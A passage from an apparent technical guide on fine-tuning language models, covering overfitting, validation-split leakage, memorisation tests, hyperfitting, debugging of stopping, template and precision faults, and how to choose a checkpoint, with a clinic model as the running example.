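where p is now the probability of the whole correct answer. The loss is low once the answer is likely to appear within N attempts, so training has little effect on an example after p passes about 1/N. In the version of their experiment with written reasoning, setting N to 64 raised pass@64 after five epochs from 60.9% to 64.3% and lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%.

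### When narrower output is better

Low entropy isn't a fault in itself. When a patient asks a clinic's model about a dose, variety has no value, and a model that spreads its probability over several doses is more likely to give a wrong one. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove that when a system takes only a few samples, the best strategy is to put high confidence in the most likely answer. Hyperfitted models also have very low entropy, yet they write less repetitive text under greedy decoding.

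Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) provide evidence in *SED-SFT* that a sharper model can be more accurate. They fine-tuned two instruction models on 20,000 examples with several losses and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. One loss, DFT, weights each token by the model's confidence in it. The smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave the least varied answers when trained with DFT, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3 compared with 43.1 for cross-entropy. Both models were also most accurate with DFT. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B averaged 54.2% with DFT and 43.3% with cross-entropy.

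DFT's advantage disappeared after a round of RL, which depends on the model producing varied outputs. Cross-entropy then led DFT by 56.0% to 55.4% on the Qwen model and by 35.7% to 31.0% on the Llama model.

Chen, Liu and Meng's loss adds to cross-entropy a penalty of (p − ½)², which discourages near-certain predictions. The penalty applies only where the model's predictions include several plausible next tokens, since variety in the middle of a fixed expression adds mistakes. After fine-tuning, both models scored slightly lower with this loss than with cross-entropy. After RL, they scored highest with it, at 57.2% and 37.7%. GEM, which also makes answers more varied but applies at every position, gave both models lower scores after RL than cross-entropy did.

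## Overfitting to narrow data

A model overfits when it learns details of individual training examples that don't carry over to new ones. In its first epoch on the clinic's data, the model mostly learns what the answers have in common, such as their tone and usual advice, which also helps it answer new questions. By the tenth epoch, it has little left to learn except details of individual cases, such as one patient's knee injury at Easter.

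A fine-tuning set is usually small enough for the model to memorise completely. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, and the original model predicts them with a loss of 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token. Storing every answer word for word would take about 720,000 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model can store 22,000 times as much, even at 2 bits per parameter, the lower of the estimates that Marek and colleagues cite.

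In the textbook case, as in the *MiniGPT* run on Shakespeare, validation loss rises when this memorising begins. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern in small diffusion language models trained from scratch on different amounts of text. Validation loss fell at first, then rose sharply just as the models began to reproduce training text. The upturn came proportionally later with more training text. Stopping training at the upturn would have prevented the copying.

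A model can also get worse before validation loss starts to rise. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on people's real comments, each labelled with the position it took. Validation loss fell from 4.35 to 2.51 in the first epoch, then rose to 2.67 by the third while training loss kept falling. The researchers chose one checkpoint from each of three runs by its score on validation labels. On the test set, these checkpoints labelled 19.5% of positions correctly, compared with 27.8% for the original model.

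Even after three epochs, the loss was far below its starting value, so the model had become much better at predicting real comments while getting worse at the task. Some of the drop in task performance comes from the scoring. The fine-tuned model answered "OTHER" more often, which was a valid label in training but always an error on this test. Some of its outputs also reached the length limit before giving a label.

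### When validation text isn't really new

Validation loss reveals overfitting only if the validation examples are new to the model. Suppose one of the clinic's doctors pastes the same paragraph about sprained ankles into dozens of answers, and some patients send the same question twice. If the engineers hold out a random tenth of the answers, many of these will have a near-copy in the training set. In this invented example, 40% of the validation answers do:

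| | Loss on near-copies | Loss on new answers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After 1 epoch | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| After 4 epochs | 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.36 |

The model does best on new answers after one epoch, and by the fourth it does worse than the original model. The validation loss falls throughout because memorising the training text also helps with the near-copies in the validation set. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word the more copies of it the training data contains.

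*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measures such a leak in a small language model fine-tuned to sort purchase records into categories. With a random split, accuracy was 43.8%. It was 54.0% on test records whose text also appeared in the training set and 29.6% on the rest, which implies that nearly 60% of the test records had a copy in training. With identical records kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 40.4%. This is well above 29.6%, probably because records that appear only once tend to be unusual and hard to classify.

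Leakage also inflates scores by different amounts for different methods, so no standard correction can fix a published score. When the researchers corrected the split, the score fell by 8.6 points for a simple program that looks up the most similar training record and by 3.4 points for the language model.

A leak doesn't require copies. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how long a line of code will last before someone removes it. This isn't a language model, but the experiment isolates the effect of the split, because the researchers changed nothing else. The score is the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5:

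| How the researchers separated training and test lines | Score |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By directory, or by the change that added them | about 0.75 |
| By date | 0.72 |

Every input to the model was known when the line was written, so none directly contained later information. But one change to a program often adds lines to several files, and a split by file can put some of those lines in the training set and others in the test set. In the clinic's data, answers that share a doctor, a template or a patient are linked in a similar way.

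### Splitting by source or date

The remedy is to group related examples and keep each group on one side of the split. For long documents, this has to happen before chunking. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship attribution in Romanian texts, assigns each whole text to training, validation or test and only then divides it into chunks. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) applies the same rule to student essays, whose overlapping chunks would otherwise put the same sentences on both sides.

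Examples can also be grouped by the person who wrote them. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI split the prompts by user, so no one's prompts appeared in both training and validation (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). It also removed prompts that began with the same long passage and kept at most 200 from any user. Chang and colleagues kept all rewordings of a mathematics question on the same side of the split, but note that two different source questions can still mean nearly the same thing.

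A split by date imitates real use, since the clinic's model will answer questions that patients haven't asked yet. But a single cutoff date may be unusual. In the code study, the score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoffs, so the researchers recommend testing several and reporting the spread.

The right validation split depends on what the clinic wants to know. Holding out one doctor's answers tests whether the model can predict answers from a doctor who is not in the training data. Some of the extra loss will come from that doctor's phrasing, which matters little if patients will only see answers in the clinic's usual style.

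An accidental split by source can mislead too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a project that trained language models from scratch on Polish texts written before 1918. By default, the training program sorted the files by name and held out the last 1% of the text. The file names began with a code for the source, so the validation set would have contained all 2,714 documents from one digital library, while the training set would have come entirely from the Internet Archive. The researchers instead removed duplicates, drew the validation documents at random from each source, and then searched for text that still appeared in both sets.

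### Testing for copying

The most direct test for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a training example and see whether it writes the rest word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) applies this test to invented documents, which a model can't have seen before fine-tuning. As training continued, models completed more of the training documents exactly. They completed almost none of the validation documents exactly at any point, so the exact completions came from memory rather than guessing. Validation loss fell and then rose, which is the textbook pattern for overfitting.

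Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts bring out more memorised text, so a short opening can miss text that the model has stored. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that the larger the model, the fewer times it had to see each example before it could reproduce 90% of the training data.

Giving the model the start of a training example and having it complete the rest shows what it can copy, but patients won't normally type the opening of someone else's answer. A second test uses ordinary prompts and finds the longest run of tokens each output shares with the training data. The same test on the original model is needed for comparison, since common phrases will match the training data by chance.

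### Better answers at a higher loss

Researchers training early chat models found that output often doesn't get worse when validation loss starts to rise, so stopping training at that point can be too early. OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT for 16 epochs on answers to about 13,000 prompts. Judged by validation loss, the model was overfitting after one epoch, but further training improved both people's ratings and the scores from a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. OpenAI chose the final checkpoint by reward score.

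In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question site Stack Exchange rose, and so did ChatGPT's grades for its answers. The team trained for 15 epochs and used 50 development prompts to pick checkpoints by hand from between the 5th and 10th.

The grades are weaker evidence than OpenAI's human ratings. ChatGPT was told to give the top grade only to answers that were easy to follow because of headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so some of the rise may reflect formatting. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) later used a judge that corrects for answer length, and a Mistral model's win rate on 100 held-out prompts was highest at the 11th epoch.

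### Hyperfitting

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took this much further in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, overfitting four language models on purpose. They fine-tuned the models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. The learning rate was low, but by the end the training loss was close to zero. The validation loss never improved.

The researchers took 300 passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction, and had each model continue the first 32 tokens of each passage. People then compared the continuations with the original text. The percentages below show how often they rated Llama 3.1 8B's text at least as good. The lengths include the 32-token opening.

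| Model and decoding | Perplexity on the originals | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, greedy | 13.1 | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Before, sampling | 13.1 | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Hyperfitted, greedy | 103 | 50.1% | 42.9% |

The loss rose from 2.57 to 4.63 nats per token, a very large increase for fine-tuning, while the text generated by greedy decoding became much better. On the longer texts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama improved from 34.4% to 52.4%, and TinyLlama from 4.9% to 34.3%.

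Most of the improvement came from reducing the severe repetition that the original 8B model produced under greedy decoding. Ordinary sampling also fixed much of that repetition. Hyperfitting scored only 4.4 points higher than sampling on the longer texts and no higher on the shorter ones.

The hyperfitted models rarely copied their training data. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than 10 tokens with it. For the 8B model, the longest shared run averaged 5.8 tokens, up from 4.0 before training, although one text shared a run of 37. A filter that blocked the next token whenever the last five matched a training passage lowered the score on the longer texts only slightly, from 42.9% to 41.2%.

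One of the paper's examples shows how the loss can rise so far without hurting the text. A test passage contains the phrase "press coverage of Manchester City". After "Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The hyperfitted model gave them 92.8% and 2.0%. With greedy decoding, both models write "United", which is a good continuation. But the next word in the passage is "City", so the loss on that token rises from 1.56 to 3.91 nats. Hyperfitted models make predictions this confident almost everywhere, and the loss penalises each one that differs from the original text.

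Scores varied widely with the choice of training text, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A model hyperfitted on news scored 66.3% across the three kinds of passage, compared with 50.9% for a model hyperfitted on Wikipedia and 40.7% for one hyperfitted on fiction. The news model was the best even at continuing fiction. Changing only the order of the training examples altered about 30% of a model's top predictions.

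### More than a lower temperature

Hyperfitting makes a model more confident, as lowering the temperature does, but it also made TinyLlama's greedy text more varied, which lowering the temperature did not. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) lowered the original TinyLlama's temperature to about 0.59, which made its predictions as concentrated as the hyperfitted model's. Different words made up 39.7% of its greedy text, almost the same as before, compared with 68.4% for the hyperfitted model.

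The first half of that result was certain in advance, because lowering the temperature never changes which token is most probable and so can't change what greedy decoding produces. Any improvement in greedy text had to come from a change in how the model ranked tokens. That change was large, with the hyperfitted model's first choice matching the original's only 57% of the time. In a sample of 256 steps, 26% of its choices had ranked between 2nd and 10th in the original model, and 13% had ranked lower still.

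The new order of tokens also depends on the context. Li and colleagues found the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most and gave them a fixed boost in the original model. Even a tiny boost made the text more repetitive, so the hyperfitted model hadn't simply learned to prefer unusual words.

The effect varies between models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the share of repeated word pairs fell only from 66.2% to 65.2%, although LoRA training on the same data cut it to 24.8%. Most of the study's measures concern variety and repetition, so they don't show whether the text is accurate. A hyperfitted clinic model might write a fluent, non-repetitive answer that names the wrong drug.

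### Repeating long reasoning examples

Repetition can also improve the accuracy of reasoning models. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Every run in this table had the same number of updates, so more epochs meant fewer different examples:

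| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B's loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially with the number of epochs, while its accuracy more than doubled. Choosing a run by validation loss would have favoured the single-epoch run, which was the least accurate in the table.

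Much of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. After 32 epochs, it finished about 89%. By a rough calculation, 70% of the finished answers were correct after one epoch and 44% after 32. This suggests that repetition mainly taught the model to reach an answer. It doesn't show that the model's reasoning got worse, because after 32 epochs it was also finishing harder problems.

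Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions whose final answers were all wrong, and it performed about as well as when trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have helped, but the model's performance can hardly have depended on the examples being correct.

The gains stopped once a model could predict nearly every training token. Qwen3-4B reached that point soonest and then lost more than half its accuracy between 8 and 128 epochs. The number of examples shrank as the epochs increased, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from repetition and how much from having only 400 examples.

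*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a similar pattern with a fixed dataset. Accuracy on math and programming problems rose from the first epoch to the fifth, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that exposure bias makes some overfitting helpful, perhaps because a more confident model makes fewer random slips.

### An agent that improves after the loss turns up

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (first published in July 2026) is especially useful because it tracks both validation loss and success throughout many training runs. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B to act as an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The training examples were complete demonstrations by a much larger Qwen model. After each epoch, they measured the agent's accuracy on 3,000 held-out questions and its loss on demonstrations for 818 other held-out questions.

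In 10 of the 11 runs with a logged curve, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint with the highest success rate always came from the third epoch or later. In one seven-epoch run, the success rate rose from 45.4% after the first epoch to 49.3%, then 51.7%, and peaked at 52.1% after the sixth. Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

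The best checkpoint's measured lead is slightly too high, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the checkpoint and to measure its lead. Each success rate also has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the differences among the later epochs mean little. The gain after the first epoch is too large and consistent to be noise.

Unlike the hyperfitting study, this one sampled at a temperature of 1, so the gain can't come from fixing greedy decoding. Sharper predictions may help here by reducing slips, as in long reasoning, though the researchers didn't test this. In a second task, a text-based household simulator, all 15 runs had their best checkpoints between the fifth and eighth epochs. The researchers report no validation loss for those runs.

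### When more epochs help and when they harm

Training past the lowest validation loss tends to help when the model has to produce a single good answer. The extra epochs reduce repetition loops in greedy decoding, teach the model a required format, and help it finish a long solution or a series of searches. In each case the reference text is only one of many acceptable outputs, so the model can move further from it, raising the validation loss, and still produce an acceptable output.

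The same confidence is a drawback when a system needs variety, as Llama 3 8B's falling pass@256 showed. It can also limit the gains from later RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that accuracy right after fine-tuning kept rising with more epochs, but models with higher validation loss gained less from the RL that followed. Here validation loss was a better guide than accuracy to how much RL would help. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71. *SignalReasoner* started RL from an intermediate checkpoint because the last one left too little variety.

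Training for more epochs can also harm other tasks. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Scores on the trained kinds of problem levelled off after about 8 epochs, while scores on other kinds could fall. Instruction following fell in many of the longer runs by O'Neill and colleagues. In later epochs, a model learns any facts in its training set that it didn't already know, and learning such facts caused the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found.

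Copying from the training data is a separate risk because it can be serious even when it is rare. Copying a dozen consecutive tokens from a short story does little harm, but in the clinic's model the same number of tokens could be a patient's name and diagnosis. Neither the validation loss nor a reader's rating of the answer would show that the model had copied them.

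## Finding the cause and choosing a checkpoint

If the clinic's validation loss has fallen throughout training but the answers are worse, the cause could be forgetting, faulty training text, narrowed output or a software bug. Each needs a different fix. A software bug is usually quicker to check for than a problem with the training itself.

The training program computes validation loss from the weights in memory, using its own formatting and only the tokens it counts. An answer to a patient also depends on the saved weights, the website's formatting, the decoding settings and the stopping rule. A fault in any of these can make the answer worse but does not change the loss.

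### Answers that don't stop

A model ends its answer by generating an end-of-text token, and it learns when to do so from examples. Training programs add filler tokens to short examples so that every example in a batch has the same length, and they leave the filler out of the loss. Engineers sometimes use the end-of-text token as the filler. The program may then leave the real end-of-text tokens out of the loss too, so the model never learns to stop. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, a manual for an older version of the company's TRL training library, warns against using the end-of-text token as filler.

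Validation loss doesn't reveal the fault because the program also ignores end-of-text tokens in the validation answers. Even if it counted them, they would barely change the average loss. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 1% where it belongs, that adds 4.6 nats to the answer's total loss, or only 0.023 nats per token in a 200-token answer.

The end-of-text token can also be missing from the data. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn found that TRL's trainer didn't always add one to the examples. Printing one training example as token numbers alongside its labels is a quick check for both faults. The last real token should be the end-of-text token, and its label shouldn't be −100, the value that excludes a token from the loss.

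Sometimes the model generates the end token correctly, but the program doesn't stop. According to Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, Hugging Face's generation function takes its stopping token from a file of generation settings, never from the tokenizer. Chat models may also end a turn with a different token from the one that ends a document. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* gives the example of Qwen base models, whose end token the engineer must match to the chat template. Printing the raw output with its special tokens shows whether the model generated the right one. If it did and more text follows, the stopping rule is wrong. If it never did, the next thing to check is the training examples.

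### Prompts in a different format

A chat template adds markers around each turn of a conversation to identify the speaker. TRL applies the template automatically to conversational data. If the clinic's website sends questions without these markers, the model receives a format it never trained on, while the validation questions still have them. The opposite mismatch can also occur. In a Hugging Face forum thread about TxGemma, a user found chat markers in the output of a model meant for plain predictions, and a reply traced them to the trainer and tokenizer rather than the user's data.

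The check is to run one question through both programs and compare the token IDs up to the start of the answer. Comparing the visible text isn't enough, because the same text can be split into different tokens depending on what surrounds it. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the Llama 2 tokenizer turns the label "### Assistant:" into four tokens on its own and five in the middle of a prompt.

The same comparison reveals duplicated start tokens. Many models expect one start-of-text token, but the template may contain one and the tokenizer may add another. If this happens in both training and validation, the model adapts to the pair and the loss looks normal, but the website may then send only one. The harm varies between models, so it's worth generating a few answers with one start token and a few with two.

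A length limit can cut off the answers in the training and validation examples. In the *TRL* thread, where almost 30% of a small model's outputs were empty, the prompts included up to about 1,500 tokens of earlier chat. The older TRL manual gives a default limit of at most 1,024 tokens. Since the answer comes last, a limit like that would have removed it from the longest examples in both sets. Leaving out the earlier chat reduced the empty outputs to less than 10%, which fits this explanation, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

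### The wrong weights or too little precision

The same user's script also saved checkpoints too rarely to keep a copy of the best model. Validation loss was lowest at step 100, at 0.208, but the script saved a checkpoint only every 240 steps. At step 240 the loss was 0.250, and training stopped at step 300.

LoRA adds a further step because engineers usually save its small additions to the weights, called an adapter, separately from the original model. In *Different results from checkpoint evaluation when loading fine-tuned LLM model*, a user reports 93.5% validation accuracy at the end of training, but different results after saving and reloading the model. The fault is common enough that the *PEFT documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's adapter library, has a section on it.

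Programs can also merge the adapter into the original weights, and rounding may then erase part of the adapter's effect. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078, so a weight that the adapter should raise from 1 to 1.003 rounds back to 1. In June 2024, Hugging Face's list of open issues for the library included a report that merged and unmerged weights gave different results.

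The precision can change unintentionally because loading defaults differ. TRL's trainer loads a model specified by name in 32-bit precision by default, while Hugging Face's ordinary loading function now uses the precision in the model's own settings. Low precision can also corrupt the loss. A reply in *MedGemma finetuning* describes a possible overflow in half-precision training that results in a loss of zero, which could be mistaken for a perfect fit.

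Loading the saved model in the program that will serve it and recomputing the validation loss checks for most of these faults. The result should closely match the loss in the training log. If it doesn't, repeating the calculation with the adapter unmerged, and then in 32-bit precision, should locate the problem.

For batches, the MedGemma reply recommends putting filler after the text in training but before the prompt in generation, because the model hasn't learned to continue from filler. Comparing the model's answer to a prompt run alone with its answer to the same prompt in a batch of longer ones shows whether the filler is harming the output.

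### Decoding and the loss calculation

Validation loss involves no decoding, so it can't reveal a badly chosen temperature or repetition penalty. Raschka recommends starting with greedy decoding, adding sampling only once that works, and then comparing a few moderate settings. Repetition penalties and bans should be off at first. But greedy decoding can itself cause loops, so a loop that disappears at a temperature of 0.7 isn't evidence of a software fault.

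The program may also compute the loss incorrectly. At each position, the target should be the next token. If the program uses the current token instead, the model only has to copy its input, and the loss becomes very low. Raschka suggests printing a single batch with its inputs, targets, decoded text and loss on each token, which would also reveal many of the faults above.

### Tests for the remaining causes

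If the software is working correctly, the next step is to compare the original model, an early checkpoint and a late one, using the same prompts and decoding settings for all three. This shows which faults appeared during fine-tuning, since a small model may already have been making up drugs before it.

The easiest test for forgetting is to collect a few hundred passages of news, code and casual chat and compute the loss on them at every checkpoint. Chat answers generated by the original model are especially useful, because the average rise in loss on them estimates the KL divergence between the original model and the tuned one.

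Testing the model on prompts from outside the domain shows how the rise affects its performance. When O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of their four business tasks, scores on the other three fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewording a prompt brings an ability back, training has suppressed that ability rather than erased it.

To test whether the model's own text is the problem, the clinic can have it answer questions under two conditions. In one, the model gets a question and the first 100 tokens of a doctor's answer, then writes the next 100. In the other, it gets only the question and writes all 200. The clinic then compares the quality of the second 100 tokens. A doctor's opening would help any model by supplying facts, so the clinic should also run the test on the original model. Errors that come from continuing its own text are a likely cause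 of the decline only if the difference in quality between the two conditions is larger after fine-tuning.

Sampling at several temperatures helps to identify narrowed output. Ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1 should differ in wording if several wordings are acceptable. Nearly identical answers suggest that training has removed this variety, and if they are also wrong, the model may be overconfident.

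The training text also needs reading, preferably after preprocessing, because truncation and faulty cleaning show up only then. At a sampling temperature of 1, a fault should be about as common in the model's answers as in the training examples. If it is much more common in the answers, something else is amplifying it.

| Cause | Result that points to it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
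| Software fault | Answers recover after a change to the format, stopping rule, loading or decoding, without training | Answers stay bad in the simplest set-up, with matching token numbers and loss |
| Averaging | Loss on drug names, doses and numbers rises while total loss falls | Both fall together |
| Forgetting | Loss on general text rises, and answers outside the domain get worse | Neither changes |
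| Errors in the model's own text | The gap between true and self-written openings widens | Quality is similar after both |
| Faulty training text | The same fault appears in the examples at a similar rate | The fault is absent from the examples |
| Narrowed output | Repeated samples are nearly identical, and more attempts rarely help | Samples vary and often include a good answer |
| Overfitting | Loss rises on examples from a new source or later date, or answers copy long passages | Loss on new examples falls and copying is rare |

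Several rows can apply to one model, since one cause often leads to another.

### Working through the medical model

The medical model that wrote "Eye yogurt" in an answer about diabetes is a useful test case because the developer's post, *Fine-Tuning Llama 3.2 3B on Medical QA*, gives enough detail to work through part of the table.

The decoding settings are the first possible cause to check. The repair removed the ban on repeated three-token sequences, set the end-of-turn token explicitly, added a milder repetition penalty and capped answers at 256 tokens. The cap alone would have cut an endless list short. The developer concludes that the same weights could produce a collapse or a clean answer depending on the settings, but the clean answers in the post came from a retrained model. Running the old weights without the ban and with the right stopping token would have tested this conclusion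 in minutes. Short, normal answers would suggest that the decoding settings caused the collapse, while a list that repeated one item endlessly would suggest that the ban had only changed the form of an existing loop.

The training text may also be part of the cause. Encyclopedia entries made up 4,000 of the 12,000 examples originally selected, and 1,500 of 10,000 after the repair. The developer says many of the entries are lists but doesn't say how many. If long lists made up a tenth of the examples but half of the model's answers, accurate learning of the training text couldn't fully explain the lists in the answers.

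Ordinary overfitting looks less likely. At step 1,050, training loss was 2.231 and validation loss was 2.275, so the model predicted unseen examples almost as well as familiar ones. This small gap would be misleading only if the validation set contained many near-copies of training examples. General forgetting doesn't fit the evidence well either, since the model stayed controlled on questions with short, bounded answers. The developer didn't measure loss on general text or compare how the model continued true lists with how it continued lists it had written itself.

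The most plausible explanation is therefore that the examples taught the model to start lists, the model was poor at ending them, and the ban forced it to keep finding new items. Only the first test, on the old weights, would show how much each of these contributed.

The post also shows how easily a manual check can go wrong. The developer marked the old model down for recommending atenolol for high blood pressure, because beta-blockers aren't a first choice in uncomplicated cases. But the developer counted the repaired model's answer as a success even though it listed beta-blockers among the first-choice drugs.

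### Lowest loss or last checkpoint

After finding the cause, practitioners still have to choose one of the existing checkpoints, and they usually pick the one with the lowest validation loss. In September 2026, Chang and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on 75 completed fine-tuning runs, 60 on mathematics and 15 on commonsense questions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

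Each run used about 2,700 examples and lasted roughly three or nine epochs. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10 to 31 candidates per run. The choice mattered, because the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. These were the four rules:

- **Lowest loss:** choose the checkpoint that best predicts the reference answers in the validation set.
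- **Generated accuracy:** have every checkpoint answer the validation questions by greedy decoding, and choose the one with the most correct answers.
- **Agreement:** find the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, and choose the checkpoint that gives it most often. This needs no reference answers.
- **Last:** keep the final checkpoint without any validation.

Across the 75 runs, choosing by loss gave an accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 1.32 points lower. The researchers then compared all the rules on the 60 mathematics runs and on 12 new commonsense runs, for which they had fixed the method before training. They also repeated the comparison on 12 of the mathematics runs with a larger validation set of 1,024 distinct questions. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions relative to the last checkpoint:

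| Rule | 60 mathematics runs | 12 new commonsense runs | 12 mathematics runs, larger validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 | −0.96 | −0.10 |
| Generated accuracy | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.35 |
| Agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.03 |

In the first two columns, the rules based on generated answers scored 0.71 to 1.08 points higher than the lowest-loss rule, and the 95% intervals for these differences exclude zero. The intervals for the gains over the last checkpoint all include zero, so the study doesn't show that selecting by generated answers is better than using the last checkpoint. In the last column, which covers only four combinations of model and training settings, even the advantage over loss is uncertain.

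On the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to just over 300 helped the rules based on generated answers. Selection by generated accuracy improved by 0.32 points and selection by agreement by 0.29. Selection by loss improved by only 0.05 points, with an interval that includes zero, so a small validation set doesn't explain why loss did badly.

The study also measured how much choosing and grading a checkpoint on the same questions inflates its score. The researchers split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

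The learning rate in these runs declined steadily to zero, which probably favours the last checkpoint, since late updates become too small to do much harm. A run stopped while the learning rate is still high might give a different result.

If validation loss falls until the end of training, the lowest-loss checkpoint is also the last one. The 0.76-point difference can therefore come only from runs in which the lowest loss occurred earlier, so the study is mainly evidence about models that improve after their loss has begun to rise. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found larger differences of the same kind in search agents. When text gets worse while loss keeps falling, both rules select the last and worst checkpoint, and only testing the output can show that an earlier one is better.

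Chang and colleagues also counted only whether a short final answer was correct. They didn't measure fluency, repetition or instruction following. A checkpoint could still have scored well if its output contained the correct answer followed by rambling text.

### Where loss is still useful

O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss goes with better grades, but they compared separate one-epoch runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, not checkpoints from a single run. In that comparison, a high loss often means that a setting was badly chosen, so it is reasonable to discard high-loss runs before generating answers to grade.

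Four runs at a high learning rate produced so much unending text that the judge failed on more than 20% of their output, and the researchers left those runs out of the correlation. They describe these runs as divergent, so loss may well have been high too, but the published correlations don't cover the most obvious failures of generation. Loss also couldn't rank models from different families. On some tasks, the original Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse grades.

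A good score on the trained task isn't enough for choosing a checkpoint either. When O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on customer support, its IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, while judged task scores in their runs generally held or rose. In another test, they trained the same model on the same task for eight epochs with two learning-rate schedules. The run with the slightly lower final validation loss (0.13 versus 0.14) was much worse at following instructions, scoring 0.15 on IFEval versus 0.39.

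In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) used several kinds of evidence to choose a checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter model that shortens the files and logs a coding agent has to read. They compared the last five checkpoints on 100 segments from unfamiliar software projects, then tried them on real traffic. The final checkpoint wrote text most like the reference answers, but it shortened its input the least and was the least likely to delete useless segments. Step 2,200 was slightly ahead on the combined scores, but they released step 2,000, the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real work.

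Four tests are too few to show that step 2,000 was better, and Shi and Chen acknowledge that the later checkpoints scored nearly the same. Their approach still suits the clinic better than relying on a single number. The clinic can treat the last checkpoint as the default, compare a few earlier ones on generated answers, and switch only if an earlier one is clearly better on new prompts and no worse outside the domain.

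### Validation sets built around abilities

Generating and grading answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of time and compute, so a validation loss that better predicts answer quality would still be useful. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the usual loss failing to predict benchmark scores reliably. A new way of mixing training datasets gave two large models the lowest average validation perplexity of all the mixes, but not consistently the best benchmark scores. The researchers attribute this to differences between the validation set and the benchmarks.

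In May 2026, Sun and colleagues built a set of texts for measuring loss separately in six areas of ability, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They started with questions from 16 benchmarks. One language model extracted the concepts behind each question, and a search program found web passages about those concepts. Another model discarded irrelevant passages, and a model then rewrote the rest as new questions with analyses and solutions. This produced 86,102 texts.

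They related the loss L in an area to the average benchmark score there with an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(α · (L − β))).

Here γ is the score from guessing, β is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and α sets the curve's steepness. With four options per question, γ is 0.25, so a model whose loss equals β should score 0.625.

For general knowledge, the curve's typical error across open models was about 2.6 points out of 100. It was 4.8 points when the researchers used the web passages without rewriting them, and 8.5 when they filled the correct answers into the benchmark questions. Rewriting the passages seems to reduce the error, though the text still comes indirectly from the benchmarks it is used to predict. Sun and colleagues add that different tokenizers make losses hard to compare between model families, which isn't a problem within one fine-tuning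 run.

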